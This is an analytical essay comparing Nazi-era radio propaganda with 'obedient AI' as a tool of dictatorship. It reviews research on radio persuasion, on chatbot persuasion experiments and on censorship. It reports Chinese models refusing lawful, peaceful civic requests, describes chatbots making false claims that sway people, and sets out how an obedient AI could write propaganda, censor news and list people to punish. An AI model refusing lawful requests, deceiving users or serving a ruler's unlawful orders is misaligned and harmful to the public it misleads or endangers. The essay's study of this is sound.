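# Broadcast media and obedient AI compared as instruments of rule

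## The radio precedent and the argument drawn from it

Broadcasting sends one programme to a whole audience at once, by radio or television, with no channel for reply. Commercial radio began in the United States in 1920 and licensed radio in Germany in 1923, and by the 1930s dictators relied on it to govern. Most of those dictatorships have gone, but broadcasting remains, and in democracies it is now a familiar business. Some people take encouragement from this history and argue that societies will come to terms with artificial intelligence (AI) as a tool of power, as they did with broadcasting. This argument is the radio precedent. It relies on institutional adaptation, the process by which laws, courts, regulators, professions and habits come to limit the misuse of a new technology.

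### What radio gave the German government

The usual example is Germany after Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. That August, his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, opened a radio exhibition in Berlin with a speech, *The Radio as the Eighth Great Power* (1933). He predicted that radio would be to the twentieth century what the press had been to the nineteenth, and claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power, or used it as they had, without radio and the aeroplane. According to *A Lesson From 1930s Germany*, the aeroplane helped the Nazis take power, while radio helped them keep it. The order of events fits this reading, since the Nazis gained control of the radio stations only after they had taken control of the state.

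Radio was easier for the German government to control than newspapers. Germany had some four thousand newspapers, each with its own editor and readers, but its regional radio companies were already under the Reich Broadcasting Corporation, which the new government moved from the postal service to the propaganda ministry in 1933. Lisa Klaassen, in Engelsberg Ideas' *After the Eighth Great Power*, describes the result as a single channel through which a regime could define reality for a nation, and notes that coup plotters between the wars learned to seize the radio station straight after the presidential palace. Goebbels credited tight centralisation for the reach of two broadcasts on 21 March and 1 May 1933. He did not want politics on air all day, and accepted music, games and jokes provided that they did not get in the way of the government's work.

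The exhibition's main attraction was the People's Receiver, a radio that Klaassen puts at half the price of commercial models. At 76 Reichsmarks it was still expensive for a poorer household, according to German History Intersections' *Radio*. Even so, the share of households with a radio rose from 25.4 per cent in 1933 to 57.1 per cent in 1939 and 65.1 per cent in 1941, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Radio Use in Germany, 1929-1941*, though ownership was rising fast in other countries too. The same site's *Every Member of the Nation a Radio Listener* adds that the receiver's short range made foreign stations harder to pick up, and that the regime barred Jews from owning radios from 1939.

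In 1933, three in four German households had no radio, and the Nazis relied on group listening. The best inside account comes from Eugen Hadamovsky, whom Bytwerk (2007) describes as an early Nazi with technical interests who ran the sound systems at Hitler's rallies and became, roughly, national programming director for German radio. Hadamovsky (1933), in *Radio*, reports that about a million Germans, or 22 per cent of known set owners, belonged to listeners' associations. Around 1931 the Nazis set up some 3,000 listening rooms inside one of these associations, under party "radio wardens", and by December of that year they had removed its board. He also describes loudspeakers in squares, sports fields, factories and barracks, where nobody in earshot could turn them off. His figures call for some caution because he was a party member writing in the year the Nazis took power.

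Hadamovsky thought radio could influence people in ways print could not, because listeners had less control over what they heard. A newspaper reader can compare papers and drop one that prints lies, but a radio listener in 1933 knew neither the source of a programme nor its bias, and had no rival German service to turn to. By the time a newspaper commented on a broadcast, the broadcast had already influenced its listeners. He thought people joined associations to recover some of that control, and that a clever party could supply the association. Economists have since tried to measure how many minds the broadcasts changed.

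### Propaganda joined to power

Despite his enthusiasm for radio, Hadamovsky did not believe that a government could rule by it alone. His *Propaganda and National Power* (1933) argues that power resting only on propaganda is "fleeting" and can collapse from one day to the next unless organisation supports it. He quotes Mussolini as saying that no government has ever rested purely on consent, and he holds that force can be part of propaganda. He imagines a scale that runs from friendly persuasion of one person through mass propaganda, party organisation and state institutions to terror and martial law, with a skilled government moving up and down it as needed. In his chapter on radio, he mocks the idea that a party in power could dispense with organisations and simply issue commands, arguing that no command has ever been carried out without an organisation.

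This claim is about keeping power. Hadamovsky also calls propaganda the art by which the powerless overcome the powerful, citing Lenin, Mussolini and Hitler, who all started with almost nothing. He did not speak for the whole regime, either. Rüdiger (2014), in *Eugen Hadamovsky e a teoria da propaganda totalitária na Alemanha nazista*, reads him as the theorist of a coercive wing that valued organisation and compulsion more than persuasion. Goebbels, by contrast, thought that an established dictatorship could govern with very little coercion if its propaganda was good. Hadamovsky's book never reached a second edition, so it is hard to treat it as official doctrine. Still, it is significant that he put organisation first even though his career was in radio.

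If he was right, radio never freed rulers from labour dependence, meaning the need for many people to carry out orders, any of whom may refuse, delay or leak information. People still had to run the listening rooms, watch for bored or hostile listeners, and deal with them.

### Obedient AI

Obedient AI reliably follows the orders of its controller, a person or small group, even when those orders are unlawful or harmful. This is a possible product, but today's commercial models decline some requests and sometimes fail to follow the ones they accept. The abilities that would make such a product useful to a ruler already exist. By late 2026, AI systems commonly work as agents. A person sets a goal, and the system plans the steps, writes and runs software, reads documents, sends messages and checks its results. Agents work alone or in large teams, and they often finish software tasks that would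 take a skilled person a day or more. Broadcasting carried a ruler's words to people who then had to act on them, whereas an agent can carry out some of the actions itself.

### The argument in full

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the radio precedent runs like this:

1. Broadcasting gave rulers a powerful new instrument, and some of them used it to build and keep dictatorships.
2. Over the following decades, institutional adaptation brought that misuse under control in much of the world.
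3. AI is an instrument of the same general kind: powerful, open to misuse by rulers, and new to the institutions that would have to limit it.
4. The fate of an earlier instrument is a good guide to the fate of a later one of the same kind.

Therefore, institutions will probably adapt to AI as well.

Few writers state all of this, and most who argue along these lines have milder dangers in mind than dictatorship. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a technology think tank, describes a "Tech Panic Cycle" in which fears of a new technology rise, peak and fade as the public grows familiar with it and markets adapt. Its examples include the fear that radio would destroy the record industry, and it expects generative AI to follow the same curve. In the local newspaper column *Mind Control, Monopolies, and AI*, Marrin (2025) starts from a Detroit report of December 1924 about public fears of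 wireless, which familiarity and regulation later eased, and finds the same worries in present talk about AI. Others draw on older media. In a World Economic Forum interview (2024), the media theorist Jeff Jarvis argues from the history of print that nobody need fear the latest leap in communications. Reason, a libertarian magazine, recalls that faked photographs led to calls for a ban in the 1910s, that Congress did not pass one, and that politics survived. The National Archives' *When New Communications Media Reach Maturity* (2020) is more careful. It compares present disruption with that of the period when Herbert Hoover dealt with radio as secretary of commerce, but opens with a warning that close historical analogies are perilous.

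The panic cycle is a poor foundation for the argument about rule because it collects fears that never came true, and the fear that dictators would use radio did come true. Stephen's *Legends of the ancient web*, a short notice of a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, describes radio going from fledgling technology to "potent political weapon" in less than four decades. The radio precedent therefore has to rest on the fact that societies recovered from real harm. That argument is more honest but less comforting, because a person can accept its conclusion and still dread the years before the recovery.

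Another weakness of Premise 2 is that its evidence of danger comes from Germany, while most of its evidence of adaptation comes from the United States. John (2025), a historian of communications, describes how American regulators licensed stations from 1927, curbed the big networks in the early 1940s and for decades required broadcasters to air a range of views. But those regulators faced commercial networks, not a dictator with a propaganda ministry, and John adds that the United States exported its pluralist approach to much of the world after the Second World War. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Great Reckoning* criticizes the United States for keeping democratic oversight of radio to a minimum. *A Lesson From 1930s Germany* instead warns that well-meant rules giving the state control of a medium can backfire. Historians dispute whether democracies adapted to broadcasting or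 whether the dictatorships that exploited it were simply defeated.

### When a difference counts against the argument

To argue from analogy is to infer that a case will turn out the way a similar case did. Any two cases differ in countless ways, but a difference weakens the analogy only if it involves a cause of the earlier outcome. For example, radio sets used glass valves and AI runs on chips in data centres, but this difference doesn't weaken the argument because nobody thinks that glass valves helped to restrain broadcasters.

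If radio staff who refused orders helped to limit the misuse of broadcasting, then having AI do their work removes one cause of the good outcome and weakens the precedent. How much it weakens depends on whether something else could do the staff's job, such as a guardrail (a rule or technical safeguard that determines when a model declines a request), and on whether the remaining causes would have been enough without the staff. Some differences between radio and AI favour the optimist. A person using a chatbot can argue with it, whereas Hadamovsky's listener could not question the voice from Berlin. The user can also put the same question to a competitor's chatbot, at least where the government allows competitors.

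The best-known distinction between AI and earlier media comes from the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. In Harari and Gardels' *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, he says that AI "is not a tool. It's an agent." People decided what to print with a printing press and which cities to bomb with an atom bomb, but an AI can begin to make such decisions itself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay for a bookseller, he writes that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a commentary on it, let alone a new holy book.

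Several writers reject the distinction. Berkowitz (2023), in *Can We Stop Ourselves*, calls AI a tool that, like the internet, people can use to help humanity or to destroy it. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, sides with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who held that the danger of a machine comes from "what man makes of it". Jarvis similarly told the World Economic Forum that people can be dangerous with a technology that is not dangerous in itself. The objection is strong for obedient AI in particular. If an AI reliably follows orders, its controller chooses which city to bomb, just as Goebbels chose what went on the air.

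But "agent" covers both choosing a goal and carrying it out, and the objection deals only with choosing. A police officer who makes an arrest on orders serves somebody else's decision, but is still an agent in a way that a microphone is not. An obedient AI leaves the choice of goal to the ruler and takes over some of the work of carrying it out, work that required organisations full of people in Hadamovsky's Germany. In this narrower form, Harari's distinction passes the test, provided that the people in those organisations were part of what held rulers back.

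Harari's own history suggests that rulers had reason to fear their subordinates. He tells Gardels that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, while subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens. He means this as a warning to dictators that, by adopting AI, they would take on a subordinate far more powerful than themselves. The warning assumes that they could not control the AI. If the AI is obedient, the ruler instead gains a capable subordinate that will not plot against him.

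Harari also offers his own explanation for the dictatorships' failure. He argues that people at the centre of a state like the Soviet Union could not process so much information, but that an AI in their place might. He concedes that AI also makes mistakes, and that a dictatorship has no way of correcting them. His theory is about why centralised economies fell behind, and it explains little about how open societies restrained their broadcasters.

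Four things may explain that restraint and the limits on what even dictators could do with a radio station: there was time to respond, staff could refuse, outsiders could hear abuse, and separate organisations did separate jobs.

Radio spread over decades. The United States had commercial broadcasting for seven years before it had a radio commission, and radios did not reach half of German households until about 1939. Klaassen writes in Engelsberg Ideas that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch in November 2022. But those users were people trying a chatbot, and governments may take much longer to reorganize around AI, as those who see it as a normal technology expect.

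Stations also needed announcers, writers and engineers. According to Rüdiger, Hadamovsky took steps after 1933 to control who could get a job in broadcasting, which suggests that the staff made a difference.

A government's supporters, its opponents, foreign diplomats and the neighbours all heard the same radio programme, so the government could not broadcast a lie to its supporters and hide it from everyone else. An AI system can hold a different private conversation with each person, and its controller never has to make the instructions it was given public.

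Finally, a transmitter could not find out who had stopped listening, or arrest them. Hadamovsky condemned the Soviet Union for its bloodshed, but he used it to illustrate how propaganda and force work together. Its secret police worked alongside the party's press and stood ready to punish people wherever indifference or sabotage blocked the message. That took at least two large organizations, each with its own chiefs and rivalries, and a ruler had to keep both loyal. Copies of one obedient AI could write the message, read the replies and list the people to punish.

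## Persuasion by one broadcast and by separate conversations

Goebbels could not measure how much the Nazis owed to radio, and historians still disagree about whether Nazi propaganda achieved much that would not have happened without it. Economists studying 1930s radio have had to compare people who happened to live within range of a station with people who did not. Chatbots are easier to study because researchers can choose at random who talks to one and then ask everyone the same questions.

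### Radio and the Nazi vote

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used two abrupt changes in what German stations broadcast. From 1926 to 1928, the stations kept out of politics. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against Germany's reparations for the First World War, and the government responded by putting its own ministers and allies on the air. Nazi politicians spoke on the radio only four times between 1923 and 29 January 1933, the day before Hitler became chancellor. In the campaign for the election of 5 March, they spoke 28 times, and Hitler gave 16 of those speeches.

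The economists then worked out who could hear all this. From the location, frequency and power of each transmitter, they calculated the strength of the signal in more than 900 districts, and they checked that a stronger signal went with more radio subscriptions. Their main equation, slightly simplified, is:

Nazi vote share = β × slant × exposure + district effect + election effect + controls

Slant is 0 for the 1928 election, −1 for the elections from 1930 to 1932, when radio favoured the government, and +1 for March 1933. Exposure is either signal strength or the share of households expected to subscribe at that strength. The district effect controls for fixed differences between districts, and the election effect controls for national swings. If β is positive, radio moved votes in the direction its content leaned.

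Where predicted radio subscriptions were 8.2 percentage points higher, the Nazi vote grew by 1.8 points less between 1928 and 1930, and by 1.0 point more between November 1932 and March 1933. The economists estimate that without any radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930 instead of the actual 18.2 per cent, and 41.0 per cent in March 1933 instead of 43.9 per cent. The estimates for no radio are extrapolations, since every district had some radio.

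Transmitters stood in or near big cities, where people might have voted differently anyway, so the economists controlled for population, distance to the nearest big city, occupation, religion and votes cast in 1924. They also found that signal strength did not predict the Nazi vote in 1928, before radio turned political. The best evidence that radio itself mattered is that its effect changed direction when the content did, even when they held the signal fixed at its level in a single year. A hidden difference between districts could explain this only if its own effect had reversed at the same time.

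Goebbels was therefore wrong about how his party came to power. Radio held the Nazi vote down for more than three years because the party's opponents controlled the stations. He was more accurate about what happened next, since five weeks of Nazi broadcasting undid the effect of the earlier programmes.

### The persuasion rate

A change in vote share is a poor measure of how persuasive a message is. It depends on how many people heard the message, and on how many already agreed with it and so could not be won over. Economists therefore use the persuasion rate, the percentage of people not already convinced whom a message wins over, among those it reaches:

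persuasion rate = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here yT is the share of the treatment group who do what the message asks, and yC is the share of the control group who do. The terms eT and eC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who received the message. The last term, y0, is the share who would have done it with no message. All five are fractions between 0 and 1.

Suppose support for a party is 30 per cent in a town without radio, and 33 per cent in an otherwise identical town where everyone hears the party's broadcast. The broadcast won over three of the 70 people in every hundred who would not otherwise have supported the party, so the persuasion rate is 3/70, or about 4.3 per cent. If only half the town had heard it, the same three-point difference would imply a rate of about 8.6 per cent.

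Assuming four voters per radio subscription, Adena and colleagues estimate persuasion rates of 36.8 per cent for the government's broadcasts in 1930 and 9.8 per cent for the Nazi broadcasts in 1933. The Nazi campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. It is also easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it, because dissuasion succeeds even if the voter stays at home. The gap therefore does not mean that the Weimar government had better propagandists.

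### Recruits, denunciations and backfire

Radio had a larger effect on party membership than on votes. In 1932, reception had no clear relation to the number of people who joined the Nazi Party. Between February and May 1933, more people joined where reception was better. The economists attribute 58 per cent of the new members in the first two months of Nazi radio to the broadcasts. Some of these recruits may have believed what they heard, while others may have concluded that the Nazis would stay in power.

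Elections after 1933 cannot be used to measure public opinion, so Adena and colleagues used two signs of active antisemitism. They counted the Jews deported from each city before 1942, because most Gestapo cases against Jews began with a denunciation by local people. They also counted antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938. Where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger, there were 21 per cent more deportations and 22 per cent more letters. Reception made no clear difference to attacks on synagogues in November 1938, which party officials largely organised.

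These averages combine opposite results from two groups of cities. In German cities that had pogroms during the Black Death of 1348–50, radio's effect on deportations and letters was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In cities that had Jewish communities then but no pogroms, a stronger signal was associated with 28 per cent fewer deportations and 45 per cent fewer letters. The broadcasts also had more effect where an extreme nationalist party had done well in 1924, a more recent sign of prejudice.

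The economists suggest that people who heard claims they knew to be false came to think worse of the regime. The backfire in tolerant cities, where the broadcasts reduced hostility, is also evidence that radio changed beliefs. If the broadcasts had only reassured antisemites that they would not be punished, hostility in those cities might have stayed the same, but it would not have fallen.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

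The best-known study of radio and mass violence is Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), about the Rwandan station RTLM, which called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority in 1994. Using village-level data on radio reception and participation in the killing, he attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10 per cent of the violence, to the station. The broadcasts led more militia members and more ordinary civilians to take part. Militia violence also rose in villages near those with reception, and he estimates that this spillover accounted for more of the militia violence than the direct effect did.

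A map of reception shows who could have listened, not who did. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* also points out that an estimate of the station's average effect cannot disprove the political scientist Scott Straus's argument that the broadcasts mattered only within "a broader context of violence". Even if the estimate is right, about nine-tenths of the violence would have happened without the station.

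### Experiments with chatbots

In most experiments on AI persuasion, people rate their agreement with a political statement, talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and then rate their agreement again. A control group does something unrelated to the issue, such as chatting about a neutral topic.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, also published in *Science*) reports the largest set of experiments. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for an average of nine minutes. On average, the chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by an AI, the closest thing in the experiments to a broadcast. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 41 per cent with GPT-4o and 52 per cent with GPT-4.5,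 or roughly 10 points against 7 in both cases. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

People's choice of president is harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments that Lin and colleagues published in Nature. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Their support for that candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. This is still more than a typical political advertisement achieves. The effect reached double digits on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, about which people probably had weaker opinions.

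*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first, some participants watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that immigrants without legal status should qualify for lower college fees, while others discussed the question with a chatbot. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. However, the chatbots could say more. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words, about four times what a speaker can say in a minute. An earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), used an older model and found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion.

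Newer models are also more persuasive than people who are good at arguing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, as well as professional canvassers, the best performers in an online persuasion tournament and ordinary members of the public. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. AI moved opinions by about 13 points, debaters by 8.3, canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7. Five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

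Rulers usually care more about what people do than about how they answer surveys. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to a chatbot about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another. The chatbot versions that changed the most opinions were not the ones that got the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Nazi radio similarly drew the most letters and denunciations from places that were already antisemitic. Signing a petition is a small act, though, and no experiment has tested whether a chatbot can persuade people to denounce someone.

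### Supplying claims and tailoring them

A chatbot has an advantage over a radio speaker because it can ask people what they think, answer their objections, and try another argument if the first one fails. The speaker has to guess what listeners doubt, and any doubt he misses goes unanswered.

An AI can also tailor its messages using information about a person, and this has caused the most public alarm. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* points out that tailoring works only if different people respond differently to the same message, and calls this assumption disputed. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. This increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues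 (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The much larger British experiments did find a benefit from interaction, so the doubt is mostly about tailoring.

Supplying facts made more difference. Models told to focus on facts and evidence were 2.3 points more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. Across the different prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

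The contest with the debaters tested this more directly. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The restricted AI could still answer objections, and its conversations had as many turns as before. AI's lead therefore came from the volume of its material, not from any special skill at reading people.

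Chen and colleagues dispute part of this account. They used the same instruction to rely on information and found no overall benefit. It helped Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 but reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 points to 11.0. In their conversations, citing sources and numbers was not clearly linked to persuasion, but urging people to take a concrete action was linked to larger changes of opinion. These correlations may not be causal, since a chatbot may call for action only once a person seems to agree. The results suggest that the best instruction varies by model, but they do not undermine the experiment in which AI lost its lead when it had to slow down.

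### Limits outside the laboratory

Researchers paid the participants in these experiments for their time. Chen and colleagues distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it, and conclude that chatbots do poorly on reception because it is much easier to put an advertisement in front of millions of voters than to get them to discuss politics with a machine. They therefore thought in 2025 that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracies, though they expected the risk to grow as more people used them.

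Rulers who used radio also needed an audience, and they got one because people bought sets mainly for music, sport and entertainment and heard the politics as well. The Nazis added listening rooms and loudspeakers for people without a set. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week for work, study and advice, so a ruler who controlled a popular assistant would already have an audience. It is less clear how often the assistant could bring up politics before people noticed and stopped trusting it.

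Distrust does seem to make people harder to persuade. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. But according to Nature Asia (2025), many participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments changed their minds even though they knew in advance that a machine would try to persuade them. An assistant that everyone knows belongs to a dictator might meet much more suspicion than either study could produce.

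Attempts to persuade people by chatbot may also backfire. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots with a political slant. Moderates seemed easier to convince, while some people with more extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. The study is small and these results are exploratory, but the entrenchment resembles what happened in the German cities where Nazi radio reduced hostility to Jews.

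Making false claims limits AI's power to persuade less than one might hope. In the 2025 experiments, 81 per cent of AI claims were accurate, but the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions got almost 30 per cent wrong. Participants rarely noticed. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. When the researchers behind the 2025 experiments told a model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A ruler with a bad case would therefore lose little by putting it to people who cannot check it. Germans with Jewish neighbours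 could check some of what the radio told them, but most people cannot check a statistic about immigration or tax.

Competition may be the strongest limit, but these experiments did not test it. Each participant heard one side of an issue from one chatbot and had no rival assistant to consult. German radio hurt the Nazis while their opponents ran it, but the same transmitters helped them once they had shut the other parties out. A government that licensed only one assistant would have a similar advantage.

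### A difference in degree

The second experiment by Chen and colleagues allows a rough comparison with radio. The chatbots always argued against the participant's existing opinion, so almost nobody would have held the new opinion without the conversation (y0 is close to 0). Everyone in the treatment group had a conversation (eT − eC is 1). The change in opinion is therefore close to a persuasion rate.

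| Message | Persuasion rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weimar government radio, 1930 | 36.8% | Adena and colleagues |
| Nazi radio, 1933 | 9.8% | Adena and colleagues |
| Fox News television, United States | 12% | Adena and colleagues, from earlier research |
| Independent Russian television, 1999, against the government party | 65% | Adena and colleagues, from earlier research |
| Four AI models, 2025 | roughly 12–19% | calculated from Chen and colleagues |

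The chatbots' effects fall within the range found for older media, but the comparison probably overstates their influence. The broadcasts changed how people voted, whereas the chatbots changed answers to a survey question asked right after the conversation. But a radio campaign lasted weeks and a conversation took minutes. Nobody yet knows whether many conversations over several years would have a cumulative effect, or whether people would grow tired of them.

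On present evidence, conversation is more persuasive than broadcasting only in degree. It is about 50% more persuasive than a short video or a written message, and most of its effect fades within months. Hadamovsky called power that rests only on propaganda "fleeting", and nothing in these experiments suggests that better propaganda would change that. Persuasion alone therefore gives little reason to reject the radio precedent.

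Separate conversations may differ in kind from a broadcast because they let a ruler choose a different position for each listener, but this remains untested. The experiments on tailoring fixed the position that the chatbot had to defend and varied only how it argued. Nazi radio carried antisemitism to cities that rejected it as well as to cities that welcomed it, and it backfired in the first group. A chatbot could talk about jobs with people whom antisemitism would repel, while urging their neighbours to denounce someone. The gain of 0.43 points from tailoring does not measure how well that would work.

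## Who writes and censors: newsroom staff compared with language models

Putting a government's message to the public requires writing it and keeping out news that would contradict it. At a twentieth-century broadcaster, employees did both jobs, and the ruler had to trust them. Language models can now do much of this work.

### From the ministry to the microphone

Suppose workers at a large state-owned factory go on strike. The ministry decides whether and how a controlled broadcaster may report it. A writer drafts the item, an editor corrects it, a censor checks it against a list of forbidden subjects, and an announcer reads it out. All four now know about the strike and know that the government wants to hide or distort it.

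Nazi Germany's propaganda ministry gave the press its orders at daily conferences, according to SwissEduc, a Swiss website for teachers. The 1933 *Law on Editors* made journalists personally responsible for keeping unwelcome material out of print, including anything that might weaken the Reich. It applied to newspapers and political periodicals but not to radio, where the ministry already controlled the employer. An article's writer, the editor who approved it and the editor-in-chief shared responsibility for it, and every copy of a newspaper had to name its senior editors. Time's *Foreign News* reported that before the law each paper had a single "responsible editor", "usually the office bum", who went to jail for his colleagues' mistakes.

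The law also let the government decide who could be a journalist. Arolsen Archives' *Nazi Germany's Schriftleitergesetz* describes a compulsory register open only to people who could prove "Aryan" descent, and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Editors Law* adds that the press association excluded anyone married to a Jew. Journalists removed from the register could no longer work in the profession. This threat led journalists to censor themselves, so the ministry did not have to read every article before publication.

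The Soviet Union checked material before publication or broadcast. Its censorship office, Glavlit, founded in 1922, employed thousands of people, many of them inside publishing houses and newspapers. They compared texts with a secret index of forbidden subjects, including military sites, accidents and crime figures. Radio announcers read from approved scripts. The index was itself a risk, because every censor needed access to a list of what the state was hiding.

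### How staff resisted

Staff could resist without openly refusing an order. A writer could delay an item until it was out of date, and an editor could hint at the truth by prominently running an implausible official denial. Others kept or leaked their instructions. The German propaganda ministry ordered journalists to destroy their notes of its directives, but Fritz Sänger and several colleagues kept theirs, and historians now rely on them. In 1977 Tomasz Strzyżewski, a censor in communist Poland, smuggled hundreds of pages of his office's rules to Sweden, and Polish émigrés published them in London.

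Live television gave newsroom staff a chance to depart from the script in front of millions. On 14 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at the state-controlled Channel One, walked onto the set of the evening news with a sign telling viewers not to believe the propaganda. The programme cut to another report within seconds, but recordings spread around the world. A court fined her for a video she had made beforehand. She later fled the country, and another court sentenced her in her absence to eight and a half years in prison. Such defiance can matter more when it is unclear who holds power, as during the Moscow coup of 1991, when the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin resisting the plotters.

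These cases are famous partly because they are rare. Ovsyannikova had worked at Channel One for years. A few other Russian television journalists resigned, but most continued to present the war as the government wanted. Staff let some censored material through and made the censorship rules hard to keep secret, but they seldom stopped censorship.

### The same item in a language model

If a striker's sister asks a chatbot what is happening at the factory and how she can help, the answer depends on the model's training text, the guardrails its developer added, and the instructions of the operator, the company running the chatbot. The operator usually adds these instructions to every conversation as hidden text, and may also use a separate filter to block certain subjects. The model writes the answer, and nobody at the company has to read her question or know that there is a strike. The engineers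 may have set the guardrail on strikes a year earlier.

State influence can begin with the training text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models. They looked for long passages that matched news articles scripted by the Chinese government or articles from a party-approved study app. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents were on known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the material.

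The researchers then gave an older open model, Llama 2, extra training on the scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its Chinese answers about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The original model called China an autocracy, while the retrained one rejected the label and cited the country's "people's democracy". The training data of commercial models is secret, so Waight and colleagues relied on indirect evidence for those. Nine human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also gave more favourable answers about a government in its national language where the press was less free.

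The researchers accept that each of these results could have another explanation, and they think the influence so far has been unintentional. Even so, an article that a reporter copied from a government script in 2015 influenced that day's readers, and it may now also influence a model's answers to questions that nobody had asked at the time.

Operators can change a model's answers much faster than training data can. According to Waight and colleagues, xAI acknowledged that a software change had steered its chatbot, Grok, towards a particular political topic. A newspaper owner would have had to instruct a newsroom to get the same result.

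### What Chinese models refuse

China has gone furthest in turning political censorship into rules for AI companies. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes 2023 regulations that require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism. Companies must screen their training data and retrain models that produce illegal content. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also pass a security assessment before releasing it. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing process. Private companies enforce the limits set by the state, as they do on Chinese social media.

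Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each, and measured how often each model refused to answer. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 2.8 per cent for the five American models. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. Switching from Chinese to English made less difference than switching from a Chinese model to an American one, so differences in the training text probably do not explain the whole gap. The least restrictive Chinese model was released before the regulations took effect, but it also came from a university, which may explain its openness. Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons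 technology.

A high refusal rate could mean only that a model is cautious about politics in general, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested what exactly models refuse. They used four Chinese models, four American ones and two small models that anyone can download. They wrote 216 requests from an imaginary citizen about 18 topics, such as pensions, election rules and online speech. Each request had three versions, set in China, a democracy and an invented country, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Half of the requests asked for help organising other people, for example in a petition or a strike, and half asked for help with research and writing that the citizen would do alone. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. Everything the citizen proposed was lawful and peaceful.

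| Models | Set in China | Set in a democracy | Set in an invented country | Organising others | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small, downloadable | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

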